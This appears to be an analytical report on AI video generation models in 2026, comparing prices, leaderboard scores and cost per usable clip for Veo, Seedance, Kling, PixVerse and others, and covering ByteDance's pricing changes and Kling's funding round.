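Artificial Analysis may have revised its prices in those four days. Either way, PixVerse's four figures are not comparable with one another. Its own price of $4.80 matches its rate card for 1080p without sound, and the $13.44 for Kling matches Novita AI's price for 1080p without sound, which is double what Kling charged. The $18.00 is OpenAI's price for 720p with sound, and the $24.00 is Google's for either resolution with sound. The April 6 copy is also inconsistent, since its $12.00 for Veo 3.1 excludes sound and its $30.00 for Sora 2 Pro includes it.

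The last column puts all four on the same basis, using PixVerse's rate card. V6 is still the cheapest, but Kling costs 1.6 times as much instead of 2.8. Sora 2 Pro costs almost seven times as much as V6 instead of less than four, so mixing bases didn't always favor PixVerse.

PixVerse's choice of rivals helped it more, because it left out Veo 3.1 Lite, which Google had launched two days earlier. At 1080p, Lite cost eight cents per second, or $4.80 per minute. That was the same figure PixVerse gave for itself, and Google's price included sound.

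The two prices for Seedance 2.0 in the longer price table of PixVerse's guide to V6 appear to be swapped. The table lists 8.7 cents without an input video and 14.5 cents with one.

### Whether expensive models scored higher

PixVerse also quoted an Elo score of 1,343 for V6, the highest of the four models it compared. V6 scored a similar 1,339 for image-to-video in Magic Hour's *Image to Video Model Leaderboard* (2026), second to Seedance 2.0. It came fourth in text-to-video, with 1,240.

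The next table shows Artificial Analysis' scores beside the prices. The April 6 scores come from Magic Hour's copies and appear to be for silent clips, because they nearly match Artificial Analysis' later ranking of silent clips. The last column comes from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, in a version from May or later. Each column has its own scale, so scores can be compared only within a column. The Kling scores are for its 720p version.

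| Model | Dollars per second | Text-to-video, April 6 | Image-to-video, April 6 | Text-to-video with sound, May or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Lite | 0.05 | – | – | 1,075 |
| PixVerse V6 | 0.06 | 1,240 | 1,339 | 1,066 |
| Wan 2.7 | 0.10 | – | – | – |
| Sora 2 | 0.10 | 1,176 | – | 1,080 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 0.10 | 1,214 | 1,291 | 1,089 |
| Kling 3.0 | 0.126 | 1,218 | 1,267 | 1,087 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.14 | 1,274 | 1,356 | 1,211 |
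| Sora 2 Pro | 0.30 | 1,196 | – | 1,072 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.40 | 1,215 | 1,247 | 1,094 |

Lite was not yet in the April 6 rankings. In the later ranking it came 12th of 23, 19 points behind the standard Veo 3.1, which implies that viewers would choose the standard model's clip 53 times in 100. Lite was also 14 points behind Fast, although Google's own test had put Lite slightly ahead in text-to-video. With margins of error of about ten points on each score, neither result shows a large difference between Lite and Fast.

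For video with sound, all the ranked models except Seedance 2.0 scored within 28 points of each other, although their prices ranged from five to 40 cents. The highest-scoring model in that group would beat the lowest in about 54 votes out of 100. Sora 2 Pro cost six times as much as Veo 3.1 Lite and scored three points lower. Seedance 2.0 would beat the standard Veo 3.1 in 66 votes out of 100.

In image-to-video on April 6, Google's Fast model scored 44 points more than the standard one, at a quarter of the price after the April cut. PixVerse's V6 ranked above every version of Veo 3.1 in silent text-to-video but below all of them in the later ranking with sound, which suggests that its sound was weaker than its picture. Its silent score is therefore a poor guide for developers who pay for sound.

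The expensive American models did better in other rankings. On April 6 Veo 3.1 was first in Arena's text-to-video ranking and Sora 2 Pro fourth, but they were 13th and 19th at Artificial Analysis. Arena had not yet ranked Seedance 2.0 or V6, which explains part of the difference. Sora 2 Pro cost three times as much as Sora 2, but even in Arena it led by only 25 points, equivalent to winning about 54 of every 100 votes between the two.

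Wan 2.7 appeared only in a third ranking, Design Arena. It scored 1,276 there, the same as the standard Veo 3.1, which cost four times as much.

### Cost per usable clip

The Elo scores suggest that Lite is a bargain, but they don't show how often its clips are good enough to use. Magic Hour's *Sora 2 pricing* advises buyers to give every provider the same job, record the attempts, failures and charges, and compare the cost per accepted clip, including the time people spend reviewing and correcting clips.

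If an attempt costs p, checking it costs r, and a share s of attempts is usable, each usable clip costs

(p + r) / s.

For eight seconds at 720p, p is $0.40 with Lite, $0.80 with Fast at its new price and $3.20 with the standard Veo 3.1. The table shows how much more reliable than Lite the other two must be to save money, for a reviewer who earns $30 an hour:

| Minutes spent checking each attempt | How many times as often the standard model must succeed as Lite | How many times as often Fast must succeed as Lite | Lite success rate above which the standard model can't be cheaper |
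|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 2.00 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 4.1 | 1.44 | 24% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.29 | 33% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.14 | 51% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.07 | 66% |

The last column follows because no model can succeed more than 100 percent of the time. If Lite works on one attempt in four and the reviewer needs a minute per clip, even a standard model that succeeded every time would cost slightly more than Lite.

The standard model can cost less per usable clip on difficult shots once checking time is counted. If a scene with two people talking works one time in ten with Lite and five times in ten with the standard model, a usable clip costs $4.00 with Lite and $6.40 with the standard model before counting checking time. A minute of checking per attempt raises those costs to $9.00 and $7.40. For an easy shot, such as a shoe turning on a plain background, Lite might succeed 60 percent of the time and the standard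 model 80 percent. Lite would then be cheaper even with ten minutes of checking per attempt, at $9.00 compared with $10.25.

Fast needs a much smaller advantage to pay off. If someone spends five minutes on each clip, it has to succeed 14 percent more often than Lite, for example 57 times in 100 instead of 50. A studio that reviews its clips carefully would have little reason to choose Lite if Fast were even modestly more reliable, but neither Google's test nor the Elo scores show that it is.

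These calculations assume that a usable clip is worth the same whichever model made it. They don't apply to a job that needs 4K, which Lite can't produce, or to an advertisement in which a slightly better performance is worth far more than $3.

Scene length also matters. For a 15-second scene, a Lite customer has to make two eight-second clips for 80 cents and join them, while V6 can make the scene as a single clip for 90 cents. If half of all attempts work, a usable scene costs $1.60 with Lite and $1.80 with V6. Including a minute's checking per attempt, it costs $3.60 with Lite and $2.80 with V6, because the reviewer has to approve two Lite clips instead of one V6 clip. The comparison favors V6 in assuming that a 15-second clip succeeds as often as an eight-second one, but it also favors Lite in assuming that the join doesn't show.

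### Who was cheapest

Lite was the cheapest of the nine models, but others on the market cost less. LTX-2.3 Fast, an open-weights model from the Israeli company Lightricks, cost four cents per second for 1080p with sound, half Lite's price at that resolution. It scored 976, so Lite would win about 64 votes in 100 against it. P-Video, from Pruna AI, cost two cents per second at 720p, according to AIGazine's *Pruna AI's P-Video becomes fastest low-cost AI video model at $1.20/min*.

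Hailuo 2.3 Fast, from the Shanghai company MiniMax, was probably the best value for silent image-to-video. It cost $1.00 per minute, or 1.7 cents per second, and on April 6 it scored 1,246, one point less than the standard Veo 3.1.

Chinese AI models have a reputation for being cheaper than American ones, and this was largely true of video before Google launched Veo 3.1 Lite. PixVerse V6, Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0 all cost less than any version of Veo 3.1 then available. But two American models, OpenAI's Sora 2 and xAI's Grok Imagine, cost less than either Kling 3.0 or Seedance 2.0. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* gives Grok Imagine's price as $4.20 per minute with sound, or seven cents per second.

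After April 7 the generalization no longer held. The four Chinese models in the price table cost 6 to 14 cents, with a median of about 11, while the five American models and Grok Imagine cost 5 to 40 cents, with a median of 10. American companies sold both the cheapest and the most expensive models.

The reputation is better deserved if quality is considered as well as price. Seedance 2.0 had the highest scores of the nine, and in China it cost 35 percent as much as the standard Veo, though until early April only invited companies could get that price. Developers in the United States who used Higgsfield paid more than twice as much, the same as for Sora 2 Pro.

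### Why a low price need not mean a low cost

Google may have found a cheaper way to make video with Lite, but this can't be inferred from the list price alone. On April 7 Google cut the price of Fast by a third at 720p without announcing any change to the model, and its computing costs are unlikely to have fallen by a third that day.

OpenAI may also have sold Sora 2 clips to developers below cost. If Mathivanan's estimate of $1.30 per clip was right, it lost 30 cents on every ten-second clip, not counting staff costs.

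The companies' pricing also suggests that they did not simply pass on their computing costs. OpenAI charged 2.3 times as much for 1080p as for 720p with Sora 2 Pro, roughly in line with the number of pixels, but Google charged the same for both with the standard Veo 3.1. Since all these models need more computation to generate more pixels, Google must have earned less on a 1080p clip from the standard model than on a 720p one.

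A large company can afford to earn little on API sales for a long time if video helps its other businesses. Sacra's *Sora lost to Google and ByteDance* argues that AI video favors companies that can pay very large computing bills and already have a way to distribute the videos. Google also uses Veo in the Gemini app, Flow, YouTube Shorts and its office software, so developers' fees don't have to cover the whole cost of building the model. PixVerse has no comparable business to pay for its computing, but its investors can cover the cost for as long as their money lasts.

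## April to August 2026: diverging prices, new funding and Google's move to Gemini Omni

In the five months after OpenAI announced Sora's closure, AI video became more expensive for some customers and cheaper for others. ByteDance raised the price of Seedance 2.0 several-fold for subscribers to its Jimeng app, then offered developers a version at half the usual API price. Google released Gemini Omni Flash, which can edit video as well as generate it, and investors agreed to invest nearly $3 billion in Kling AI.

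### Jimeng's price rises and queues

程 (2026), in *涨价与降价并存*, an article for the Chinese technology site DoNews, described three changes to Jimeng's prices and credit allowances in about two weeks:

- The day after the Sora news, Jimeng withdrew a 60 percent discount from its senior members, and the charge for a 15-second clip rose from 45 credits to 120. So many members complained that Jimeng restored the discount within 12 hours.
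- On April 3 it opened a fast queue for Seedance 2.0, at 210 credits for a 15-second clip.
- On April 8 it reduced the first-year discount on subscriptions from 50 to 40 percent and cut the monthly allowances. The top plan went from 15,000 credits to 6,160, the middle one from 4,000 to 2,210 and the basic one from 1,080 to 725.

The increase from 45 to 120 credits came mostly from the loss of a 60 percent discount. Senior members who got the discount back paid 48 credits, close to the old price.

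The smaller allowances mattered more, because they made every credit more expensive. At half its list price of 5,199 yuan a year, the top plan cost 217 yuan a month for 15,000 credits. After April 8, new customers paid 260 yuan a month for 6,160 credits, almost three times as much per credit.

One creator calculated that the price of a 15-second clip had risen from 0.65 yuan to as much as 5.03, and that of a two-minute video from 5.2 yuan to 40.2. The 0.65 yuan is exactly what 45 credits cost on the old top plan, and the 5.03 is close to the 5.06 yuan that 120 credits cost on the new one. 程 says the 5.03 yuan figure includes the fast queue, but at the new plan's rate 210 credits would have cost 8.86 yuan.

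On the first day Seedance 2.0 was open to everyone, the wait for a clip reached eight to ten hours, and some users waited 24 hours. 程 blames the price rises on this shortage of computing power. The explanation is convincing because a queue that long means people wanted far more clips at the old price than ByteDance's chips could make.

### Seedance 2.0 Mini

On June 15 Volcano Engine introduced Seedance 2.0 Mini for developers. It charged 23 yuan per million tokens to make a video from an image and 14 yuan to make one from another video, half the standard model's rates of 46 and 28. A 15-second clip of 308,880 tokens, the example behind Seedance 2.0's launch price, therefore cost

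23 × 308,880 / 1,000,000 = 7.1 yuan,

or 0.47 yuan per second, which reports rounded to 0.5. The table follows the same clip through the changes in the app and in the API. The Jimeng rows assume the top plan, 720p, and a member who uses every credit.

| How the customer buys a 15-second clip | Yuan per clip | US cents per second |
|---|---|---|
| Jimeng before the changes, 45 credits | 0.65 | 0.6 |
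| Jimeng from April 8, 48 credits (with the senior discount) | 2.03 | 2.0 |
| Jimeng from April 8, 120 credits | 5.06 | 5.0 |
| Jimeng from April 8, fast queue, 210 credits | 8.86 | 8.7 |
| API, Seedance 2.0 | 14.2 | 13.9 |
| API, Seedance 2.0 Mini | 7.1 | 7.0 |

ByteDance's prices for developers and Jimeng members moved in opposite directions, which narrowed the gap between them. Before the changes, a developer paid 22 times as much as a member for the same clip. By mid-June, a developer who used Mini paid 1.4 times what a member paid for a 120-credit clip, and less than a member paid in the fast queue.

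Mini soon cost less in ByteDance's apps than through the API. 硅星人's *剪映和即梦，争抢Seedance* (2026) found that Jimeng, Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut) and Xiaoyunque (a simpler app for casual users) had each been advertised as the first to offer it. Jianying charged the equivalent of 0.16 to 0.25 yuan per second, Xiaoyunque as little as 0.16 and Jimeng as little as 0.15.

Jimeng's lowest rate came with a plan that cost 3,999 yuan for three months. At 0.15 yuan per second, that covers about 26,700 seconds, so a member would have to make roughly twenty 15-second clips every day to pay the advertised rate. Someone who made fewer than about six a day would have paid less through the API. Jimeng later made it easier to use up a plan. 凤凰网科技's *AI创作进入深水区，即梦开始解决创作者的另一种担忧* (2026) reported that in late November Jimeng introduced cards that extend unused credits for another month.

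### Why one company raised and lowered its prices

Subscribers and developers compete for the same chips but pay for them differently. A member who has already paid for the year brings in no more revenue by making another clip, so the heaviest users of a generous plan cost the most to serve. On Jimeng's old top plan, a member could make 333 15-second clips a month for 217 yuan, while ByteDance would have charged a developer about 4,700 yuan for the same clips. When the queue was hours long, those clips also delayed other users' clips. Smaller allowances limited how many clips each member could make, and the fast queue let people pay to go first.

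Developers pay for every second of video, so heavier use brings in more money. They are also slow to leave, because a company that has built Seedance into its product has to rewrite and retest its software to change suppliers. A low price therefore matters most while they are still choosing. 程 thinks ByteDance wanted Mini to bring high volume and products that depend on its model.

Mini may not have made the chip shortage worse. It was faster than the standard model, which suggests it needed less computing power per clip. If it needed half as much, each chip could generate twice as many clips, and ByteDance would earn the same from each chip at half the price.

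ByteDance still charged about one yuan per second for the standard model in June, so it had added a cheaper product without cutting the price of its best one. It had little need to cut that price yet because, according to 钛媒体's *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价*, Seedance's customers had almost no bargaining power in the first half of the year.

It faced competition for developers who cared more about price. From May 26, a Chinese platform for making animated dramas sold Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 at about 0.71 yuan per second for 720p. A week after Mini's launch, Alibaba released HappyHorse 1.1 at 0.9 yuan per second, or 0.54 with a discount.

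程 argued in July that 0.5 yuan per second was close to the cost of computing and that prices could hardly go lower without losses or worse quality. In August, 王 (2026) reported in *三条路线、一个赛点，谁能在AI视频的万亿牌局中笑到最后？* that MiniMax was charging 0.8 yuan per second for its open-weights model H3 at 2K, which has more than twice as many pixels as 720p. The price floor was probably lower than 程 thought, though MiniMax may have been selling at a loss.

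Kling AI offered its members discounts while Jimeng was raising prices. From April 1 to June 30, it charged members in China 20 percent fewer credits if they were on its platinum plan or above, and 10 percent fewer if they were gold members. 程 interprets this as an attempt to attract Jimeng's unhappy customers, which fits the timing, since Kling announced the discounts a week after Jimeng's first increase. If Kling had spare computing capacity, it also lost little by selling it at a discount, whereas lower prices at Jimeng would only have lengthened the queue.

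On the day the discount began, Bloomberg reported that Kling had risen to 2.6 million weekly users worldwide, based on data from the week before. The discount therefore can't explain the first users Kling gained after the Sora news.

### Gemini Omni Flash

Google introduced Gemini Omni Flash on May 19 at I/O, its annual developer conference. According to *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API*, it was at first available only to subscribers in the Gemini app, in Flow and on YouTube Shorts. Developers got preview access on June 30, at ten cents per second of 720p video with sound. That was twice the price of Veo 3.1 Lite and the same as Veo 3.1 Fast.

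Editing is the main thing Omni can do that Lite can't. A user might ask for a clip of a woman walking past a café, then ask the model to make it evening, then to change her coat. Google's software keeps a record of the session, so each instruction changes the previous clip instead of starting a new one, for up to three edits in a row. *Bringing speed and strong cost performance to the market* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) also lists swapping characters, adding objects and changing the camera angle.

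Generating a new clip with Lite can be cheaper than editing an existing one. If Google bills each revised clip as new output, each edit to an eight-second clip costs 80 cents, while a new Lite clip costs 40 cents. A clip with three edits would then cost $3.20 in total, the same as eight Lite clips or one from the standard Veo 3.1. Lite is cheaper if its new attempts succeed more than half as often as the edits do, which is likely for a simple shot but not when the clip contains a performance the user wants to keep.

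Omni could also animate a still image, but this was no reason to prefer it, because Veo 3.1 Lite could do the same for half the price. Google's new image model, Nano Banana 2 Lite, cost 3.4 cents per picture, so a customer could make 50 for $1.70, choose one and have Omni animate it for eight seconds for another 80 cents. The chosen picture becomes the first frame of the video, which makes it a more reliable draft than a trial clip.

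At first Omni lacked some features that developers already had with Veo. Google filled most of the gaps on August 27 with Omni 1.1 Flash, which it released as generally available:

| | Veo 3.1 Lite | Omni Flash, June 30 | Omni 1.1 Flash, August 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing by instruction | no | yes | yes |
| First and last frame | yes | no | yes |
| Continuing a clip | no | no | yes |
| Highest resolution | 1080p | 720p | 4K, by enlarging |

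Omni Flash was also a closer substitute for Sora 2 than Lite had been, since it made clips of three to ten seconds at the price OpenAI charged. Google released the stable version four weeks before OpenAI was due to switch off the Sora API, so Sora's remaining customers had an obvious replacement.

In voting on Arena around its API launch, Omni Flash ranked first for video generation, with a score of 1,527. It came second for editing with 1,347, behind Seedance 2.0 with 1,377, a gap that implies Seedance would win about 54 of every 100 votes between the two. In Google's own editing test, which used 504 examples, human raters preferred Omni to its rivals. In Google's image-to-video test, which used 355 pairs of images and prompts, Omni tied with Kling and xAI's Grok Imagine.

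### The retirement of Veo 2 and Veo 3

On June 15, Google announced that it would shut down Veo 2, Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast on the Gemini API on June 30, the day Omni Flash reached developers. This gave developers 15 days to change their software, compared with the six months OpenAI had given Sora's developers.

Unlike OpenAI, Google named replacements, though Veo 3.1 Lite was not among them. The Veo 3.1 models it recommended were still previews on the Gemini API, and anyone who wanted the stable versions had to move to Google Cloud's platform for businesses. Veo 3.1 Fast cost no more per second than Veo 3 Fast, because Google had already made their prices equal.

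The short notice is somewhat at odds with Google's promise in March that it was committed to video. Developers who had chosen Google because OpenAI was leaving could rely on it to offer a video model, but not to keep the same one available for long.

### Kling raises nearly $3 billion

Kling's owner, Kuaishou, wanted outside money for computing power and staff. CnTechPost's *Kuaishou plans to spin off Kling AI in $2 billion funding round* (2026) reported in May that Kuaishou hoped to raise $2 billion for Kling at a valuation of $20 billion, almost four times that of Runway, an American rival. As a separate company, Kling could raise money without Kuaishou having to keep funding it. Lee, in *Kling valued at $18 billion*, describes such spin-offs as a way for parent companies to protect themselves from the cost of their AI businesses.

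By mid-June Kuaishou had lowered its target valuation for Kling to $18 billion, according to Bloomberg's *General Atlantic in Talks to Lead Round for China's Kling AI* (2026). On July 2 it signed an agreement with 38 investors that valued Kling at $15 billion before the new money and allowed it to raise up to $3 billion. Caixin's *Kuaishou Secures Nearly $3 Billion for AI Video Unit* (2026) put the commitments at that point at 19 billion yuan ($2.8 billion). Kuaishou (2026) announced on August 31 that China's national AI fund would add 1.4 billion yuan.

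The deal closed on October 30, and Kling received 19.8 billion yuan ($2.9 billion). There was a small shortfall because two entities belonging to BlueFive, a Middle Eastern investor, had dropped out, and others took over only a little more than half of their share (徐, 2026, *可灵AI198亿元融资落地*). Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all hold small stakes in Kling, though Alibaba also sells its own two competing families of video models.

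Kling remained under the control of Kuaishou, which kept about two-thirds of the shares and a majority of the votes. Kuaishou still had to finish moving the business into the new company.

The agreement also lets investors demand their money back with simple interest of 8 percent a year if Kling has not listed its shares on a stock exchange by October 30, 2031. After five years, that would be 140 yuan for every 100 invested, or about 27.7 billion yuan if every investor asked. They have the same right if Kling fails to complete the regulatory steps for its restructuring within nine months. The $18 billion valuation is therefore a little high, because investors will pay more for shares that come with a right to a refund. However, if Kling failed to list, it might not have 27.7 billion yuan to repay them.

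### What investors were paying for

Kling's revenue had grown quickly. Kuaishou's *Discloseable transactions and connected transactions in relation to the subscription* (2026) gives revenue of about 1.1 billion yuan for 2025 and an annual rate of about $500 million in March 2026. Kling's valuation before the new funding was 30 times that annual rate. Kumar and Shaikh reported first-quarter revenue of 650 million yuan, more than four times that of a year earlier. TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI revenue tops RMB850 million in Q2* (2026) reported more than 850 million yuan for the second quarter, up more than 200 percent.

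Despite those growth rates, Kling's growth slowed after March. An annual rate of $500 million is about 850 million yuan per quarter, so Kling's average monthly revenue from April to June was roughly the same as in March. The spring discounts may have held revenue down, but DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏* cited forecasts of about 850 million yuan again for the third quarter, when the discounts were over. Kuaishou's chief executive, Cheng Yixiao, said in November that revenue was growing again after the release of Kling 4.0, thanks to professional subscribers and businesses using the API (罗, 2026, *快手程一笑：Kling 4.0上线带动可灵AI流水提升*).

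Kuaishou justified the price by predicting that advertisers, online shops, film and television companies, and makers of short dramas, animation and games would all use more AI video. These are mostly businesses that already pay for video and want it cheaper, unlike the people who made clips for fun on Sora. 王 similarly argues that investors across the industry had stopped paying for impressive technology and wanted to see customers.

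PixVerse fits that description less well. It raised 2.98 billion yuan (about $440 million) in July. In October 2025 it had 16 million monthly users and subscription revenue of more than $40 million a year, or roughly $2.50 per monthly user. Its investors were also backing a more speculative product, R1, which PixVerse released in January 2026. R1 generates video continuously while the viewer types instructions, so someone who dislikes the ending of a drama could ask for another one. 王 thinks this approach has the greatest potential of any in the industry but will be harder to make money from because it has no market yet.

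Five Chinese video companies, including Kling and PixVerse, announced nearly 30 billion yuan of funding within 20 days in July 2026. Kling accounted for about two-thirds of it.

DoNews put ByteDance's planned capital spending at about 200 billion yuan a year, ten times what Kling raised, although that has to cover all of ByteDance's businesses. 王 cites a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that revenue from ByteDance's video model, Seedance, had reached an annual rate of about $2 billion. That is four times Kling's rate in March and roughly enough to pay for the computing behind ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao. 硅星人 had earlier cited LatePost for a figure of more than one billion yuan, but its wording mixes up monthly and annual revenue. If it meant one billion a month, the annual total would be about $1.8 billion, which is consistent with the later report.

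## September to December 2026: newer models and current prices

AI video prices continued to diverge in the autumn. ByteDance charged 50 percent more for its newest model, Seedance 2.5, than for Seedance 2.0. Google cut the price of Gemini Omni Flash by 30 percent, to within two cents per second of Veo 3.1 Lite. In blind votes, an open-weights model from MiniMax caught up with the best closed models.

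### The new models and their prices

The table covers five of the newest models, all with native audio. The Chinese list prices come from 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了* (October 15, 2026), converted at 6.8 yuan to the dollar. The 1080p prices of Wan 3.0 and Seedance 2.5 come from the October 26 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*.

| Model | Longest clip | Highest resolution | Cents per second, 720p | Cents per second, 1080p |
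|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 15 seconds | 4K, by enlarging | 7 | 10 |
| Vidu Q4 Preview | 16 seconds | 4K | 9 | 11 |
| Wan 3.0 | at least 15 seconds | at least 1080p | – | 20 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 30 seconds | at least 1080p | 21 | 57 |
| Kling 4.0 | 30 seconds | 4K | not published by October 15 | not published by October 15 |

Seedance 2.5 doubles the clip length of Seedance 2.0 and accepts 50 reference files instead of 15. Users can also change one stretch of a clip by giving its time to the second. ByteDance charges 70 yuan per million tokens for 720p video without references, up from 46. If the new model uses as many tokens per second as the old one, a second costs

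70 × 20,592 / 1,000,000 = 1.44 yuan,

or about 21 cents.

Better reliability alone may not justify that increase. According to a brokerage report cited by 钛媒体, up to 90 percent of attempts with Seedance 2.0 succeed, compared with an earlier industry average of about 20 percent. At a 90 percent success rate, even a model that never failed would succeed only 11 percent more often, and Seedance 2.5 costs 52 percent more. But 90 percent is a best case, and a customer whose clips work half the time with Seedance 2.0 would break even if 76 percent worked with Seedance 2.5.

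Longer clips also make failures more expensive. If each 15 seconds of a scene has a 70 percent chance of coming out well, a usable 30-second scene costs about 62 yuan when the customer makes it as two clips. Making it as one clip costs about 88 yuan, because both halves have to succeed in the same attempt, but the scene then has no join in the middle.

Kling AI began a limited test of Kling 4.0 on September 28 and opened the model to everyone on October 15. It also introduced Kling 4.0 Flash, its first lightweight version, which it promoted as fast and good value. The previous Kling model cost about 0.9 yuan per second at 720p, 1.2 at 1080p and 3 at 4K, and 钛媒体 expected Flash to cost less.

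Kling may not have much room to cut prices. *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (胡, 2026) cites a Chinese newspaper report that Kling lost more than 2 billion yuan over 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 and doesn't expect to break even in any quarter before the end of 2028. Its spending in those 15 months was more than double its revenue of about 1.75 billion yuan.

Shengshu Technology, the Chinese company behind Vidu, advertised the lowest price of the autumn. It launched Vidu Q4 Preview on October 8 with video from 0.09 yuan (1.3 cents) per second, about a quarter of the price of Veo 3.1 Lite. That price appears to be part of a two-month offer to subscribers, which covered only some settings and would have ended around December 8. Developers paid about 0.6 yuan per second to animate an image at 720p, almost seven times as much. Vidu Q4 Preview takes up to 15 reference images and three voice recordings, so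 that a character can keep the same voice from clip to clip.

Alibaba charges a third more for Wan 3.0 at 1080p than it did for Wan 2.7. According to 胡, the company is also building the model into software for office work and teaching materials, where customers may never see a price per second.

MAGI-2, from the Chinese start-up Sand.ai, is harder to price. Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* marked its preview version as open weights in August, ranked it sixth and gave its API price as "coming soon". At least one reseller was selling MAGI-2 by November 27, when OpenArt's *MAGI-2 vs Seedance 2.5* (2026) compared the credits the two models use for the same 1080p clip.

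Vidu's API list price fell by about 5 percent from the previous version, Seedance's rose by half, and Kling had not yet published one. These prices don't support 钛媒体's description of the autumn price cuts as a "DeepSeek moment", a reference to the Chinese company whose language model came close to the leaders in early 2025 at about a tenth of the price. Temporary offers in apps are a poor guide to what businesses will pay for video next year.

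### Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash and Veo 3.1 Lite

Google announced Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash on November 5, with 15-second clips, better consistency and a 30 percent lower price (Nangia, 2026). The model was generally available from the start. Users can extend a clip by three to ten seconds at a time, up to 30 seconds in total, and supply up to six reference images.

Google bills the output at $12 per million tokens. TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), citing Google's price list, gives 5,792 tokens per second at 720p, so a second costs

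5,792 × $12 / 1,000,000 = $0.0695.

That is about seven cents, compared with ten for the two earlier versions. A 15-second clip costs $1.04. The next table sets Omni's prices beside those of the cheaper Veo models, which come from Google's price list of May 10:

| Dollars per second | 360p | 720p | 1080p | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 0.023 | 0.070 | 0.104 | 0.209 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | not offered | 0.05 | 0.08 | not offered |
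| Veo 3.1 Fast | not offered | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The 360p price is less than half of Lite's lowest price, but the picture has only a quarter as many pixels as 720p. That resolution would suit rough drafts or small previews. Omni produces 1080p and 4K video by enlarging a smaller picture, which helps explain why 4K has nine times as many pixels as 720p but costs only three times as much.

Veo 3.1 Fast now looks like poor value, since Omni costs less at every resolution and can edit. Lite is still cheaper than Omni, but by less than before. At 720p, Lite now costs less per usable clip only if it succeeds at least 72 percent as often as Omni, up from half as often in June. The threshold rises to 85 percent if each eight-second clip takes a minute to check, by someone paid $30 an hour.

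Lite was probably still on sale in early December. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026) copies Google's announcements to developers, and those from October 27 to December 3 include no retirement or price change for Lite. An earlier change would not appear there, and a current price list would be better evidence.

Google has been quick to replace other models. Omni 1.1 Flash had been generally available for only 14 weeks when, on December 3, Google began automatically sending requests for it to version 1.2, at the lower price. Developers had four weeks' notice and their software kept working, whereas users of Veo 2 and Veo 3 had 15 days to switch. But anyone who had tested prompts on version 1.1 now gets clips from a different model.

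On November 19 Google also began selling Genie 4, which generates a scene continuously while the user moves through it with the keyboard or changes it by typing. PixVerse had offered something similar with R1 in January. Genie 4 costs about ten cents per second, or $360 per hour. That price may be acceptable for training a robot or testing a film set, but few people would pay it to play a game.

### Blind rankings in October and November

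Most of the spring models had dropped out of the top group by October. On October 26 Artificial Analysis ranked 23 models at turning a still image into video with sound. The table gives the first seven and the best-known spring models below them, with prices converted from dollars per minute:

| Place | Model | Elo score | Cents per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MiniMax H3 (768p) | 1,140 | 8.0 |
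| 2 | FLUX 3 Max (720p) | 1,138 | 4.3 |
| 3 | Seedance 2.5 | 1,138 | 56.9 |
| 4 | Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | 1,132 | 15.2 |
| 5 | Wan 3.0 | 1,127 | 20.0 |
| 6 | MiniMax H3 Max | 1,125 | 9.6 |
| 7 | Seedance 2.0 | 1,121 | 37.4 |
| 12 | HappyHorse-1.0 | 1,042 | 24.0 |
| 13 | Veo 3.1 | 1,028 | 40.0 |
| 14 | PixVerse V6 | 1,024 | 11.5 |
| 15 | Veo 3.1 Fast | 1,017 | 12.0 |
| 18 | Kling 3.0 Pro | 1,000 | 16.8 |

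The ranking order among the top seven models means little. MiniMax H3 would beat Seedance 2.0, in seventh place, in only 53 of 100 votes, and Seedance 2.5 would beat it in 52. The margins of error are 15 to 18 points. The votes don't cover 30-second scenes or the use of 50 references, which are much of what the higher price buys.

The top seven models are clearly ahead of the rest. MiniMax H3 would win 66 of 100 votes against the standard Veo 3.1, which costs five times as much. Seedance 2.0 is the only spring model still in the leading group.

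Artificial Analysis lists these prices for 1080p, but the names of MiniMax H3 and FLUX 3 Max include lower resolutions, so the prices of those two models probably apply to the lower resolutions. The FLUX 3 Max price is also surprisingly low, given that the older FLUX 3 ranks eighth and costs almost seven times as much. If the price is correct, FLUX 3 Max costs less per second than Veo 3.1 Lite, even though viewers prefer it to the standard Veo 3.1 about 65% of the time.

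The rise of MiniMax H3 is the largest change since spring because the model has open weights. Earlier in the year, the best open model in the ranking of text-to-video with sound was LTX-2.3 Fast, which would have lost about 79 of 100 votes to Seedance 2.0. On November 13, gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) reported that an open-weights model was in the top three of a ranking compiled from Artificial Analysis' scores. It didn't name the model, but MiniMax H3 is the obvious candidate.

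In Artificial Analysis' scores for silent video, the open version of the Cosmos 3 image-to-video model labelled "4Step" scored 1,275, against 1,253 for the ordinary open version. The label seems to refer to the number of noise-removal steps. If so, the 4Step version needs far less computation per clip, yet voters rated it no lower. Savings of that kind would let sellers cut prices without losing money.

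Arena's voters ranked the Chinese models a little lower. In the week of November 9 to 15, Seedance 2.0 was sixth for video, Seedance 2.5 seventh and Wan 3.0 eighth, 凤凰网科技 reported. Ten weeks earlier, Wan 3.0 had entered that ranking in the top three. *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* (魏, 2026) reports that Omni 1.2 Flash took first place in two Arena rankings after its launch on November 5.

### A hands-on test of four models

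魏 also gave Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0, Vidu Q4 Preview and Wan 3.0 the same difficult prompts. Most of them described 15 seconds of action in timed steps. The aim was to find out which model could most reliably deliver a usable video once failures and retries counted. These are the results of seven of the tests:

| Scene | Best model | Some of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Two women fight in an office | Seedance 2.5 | Kling's clear spectacle lenses broke into black pieces; Wan turned a slap into a punch |
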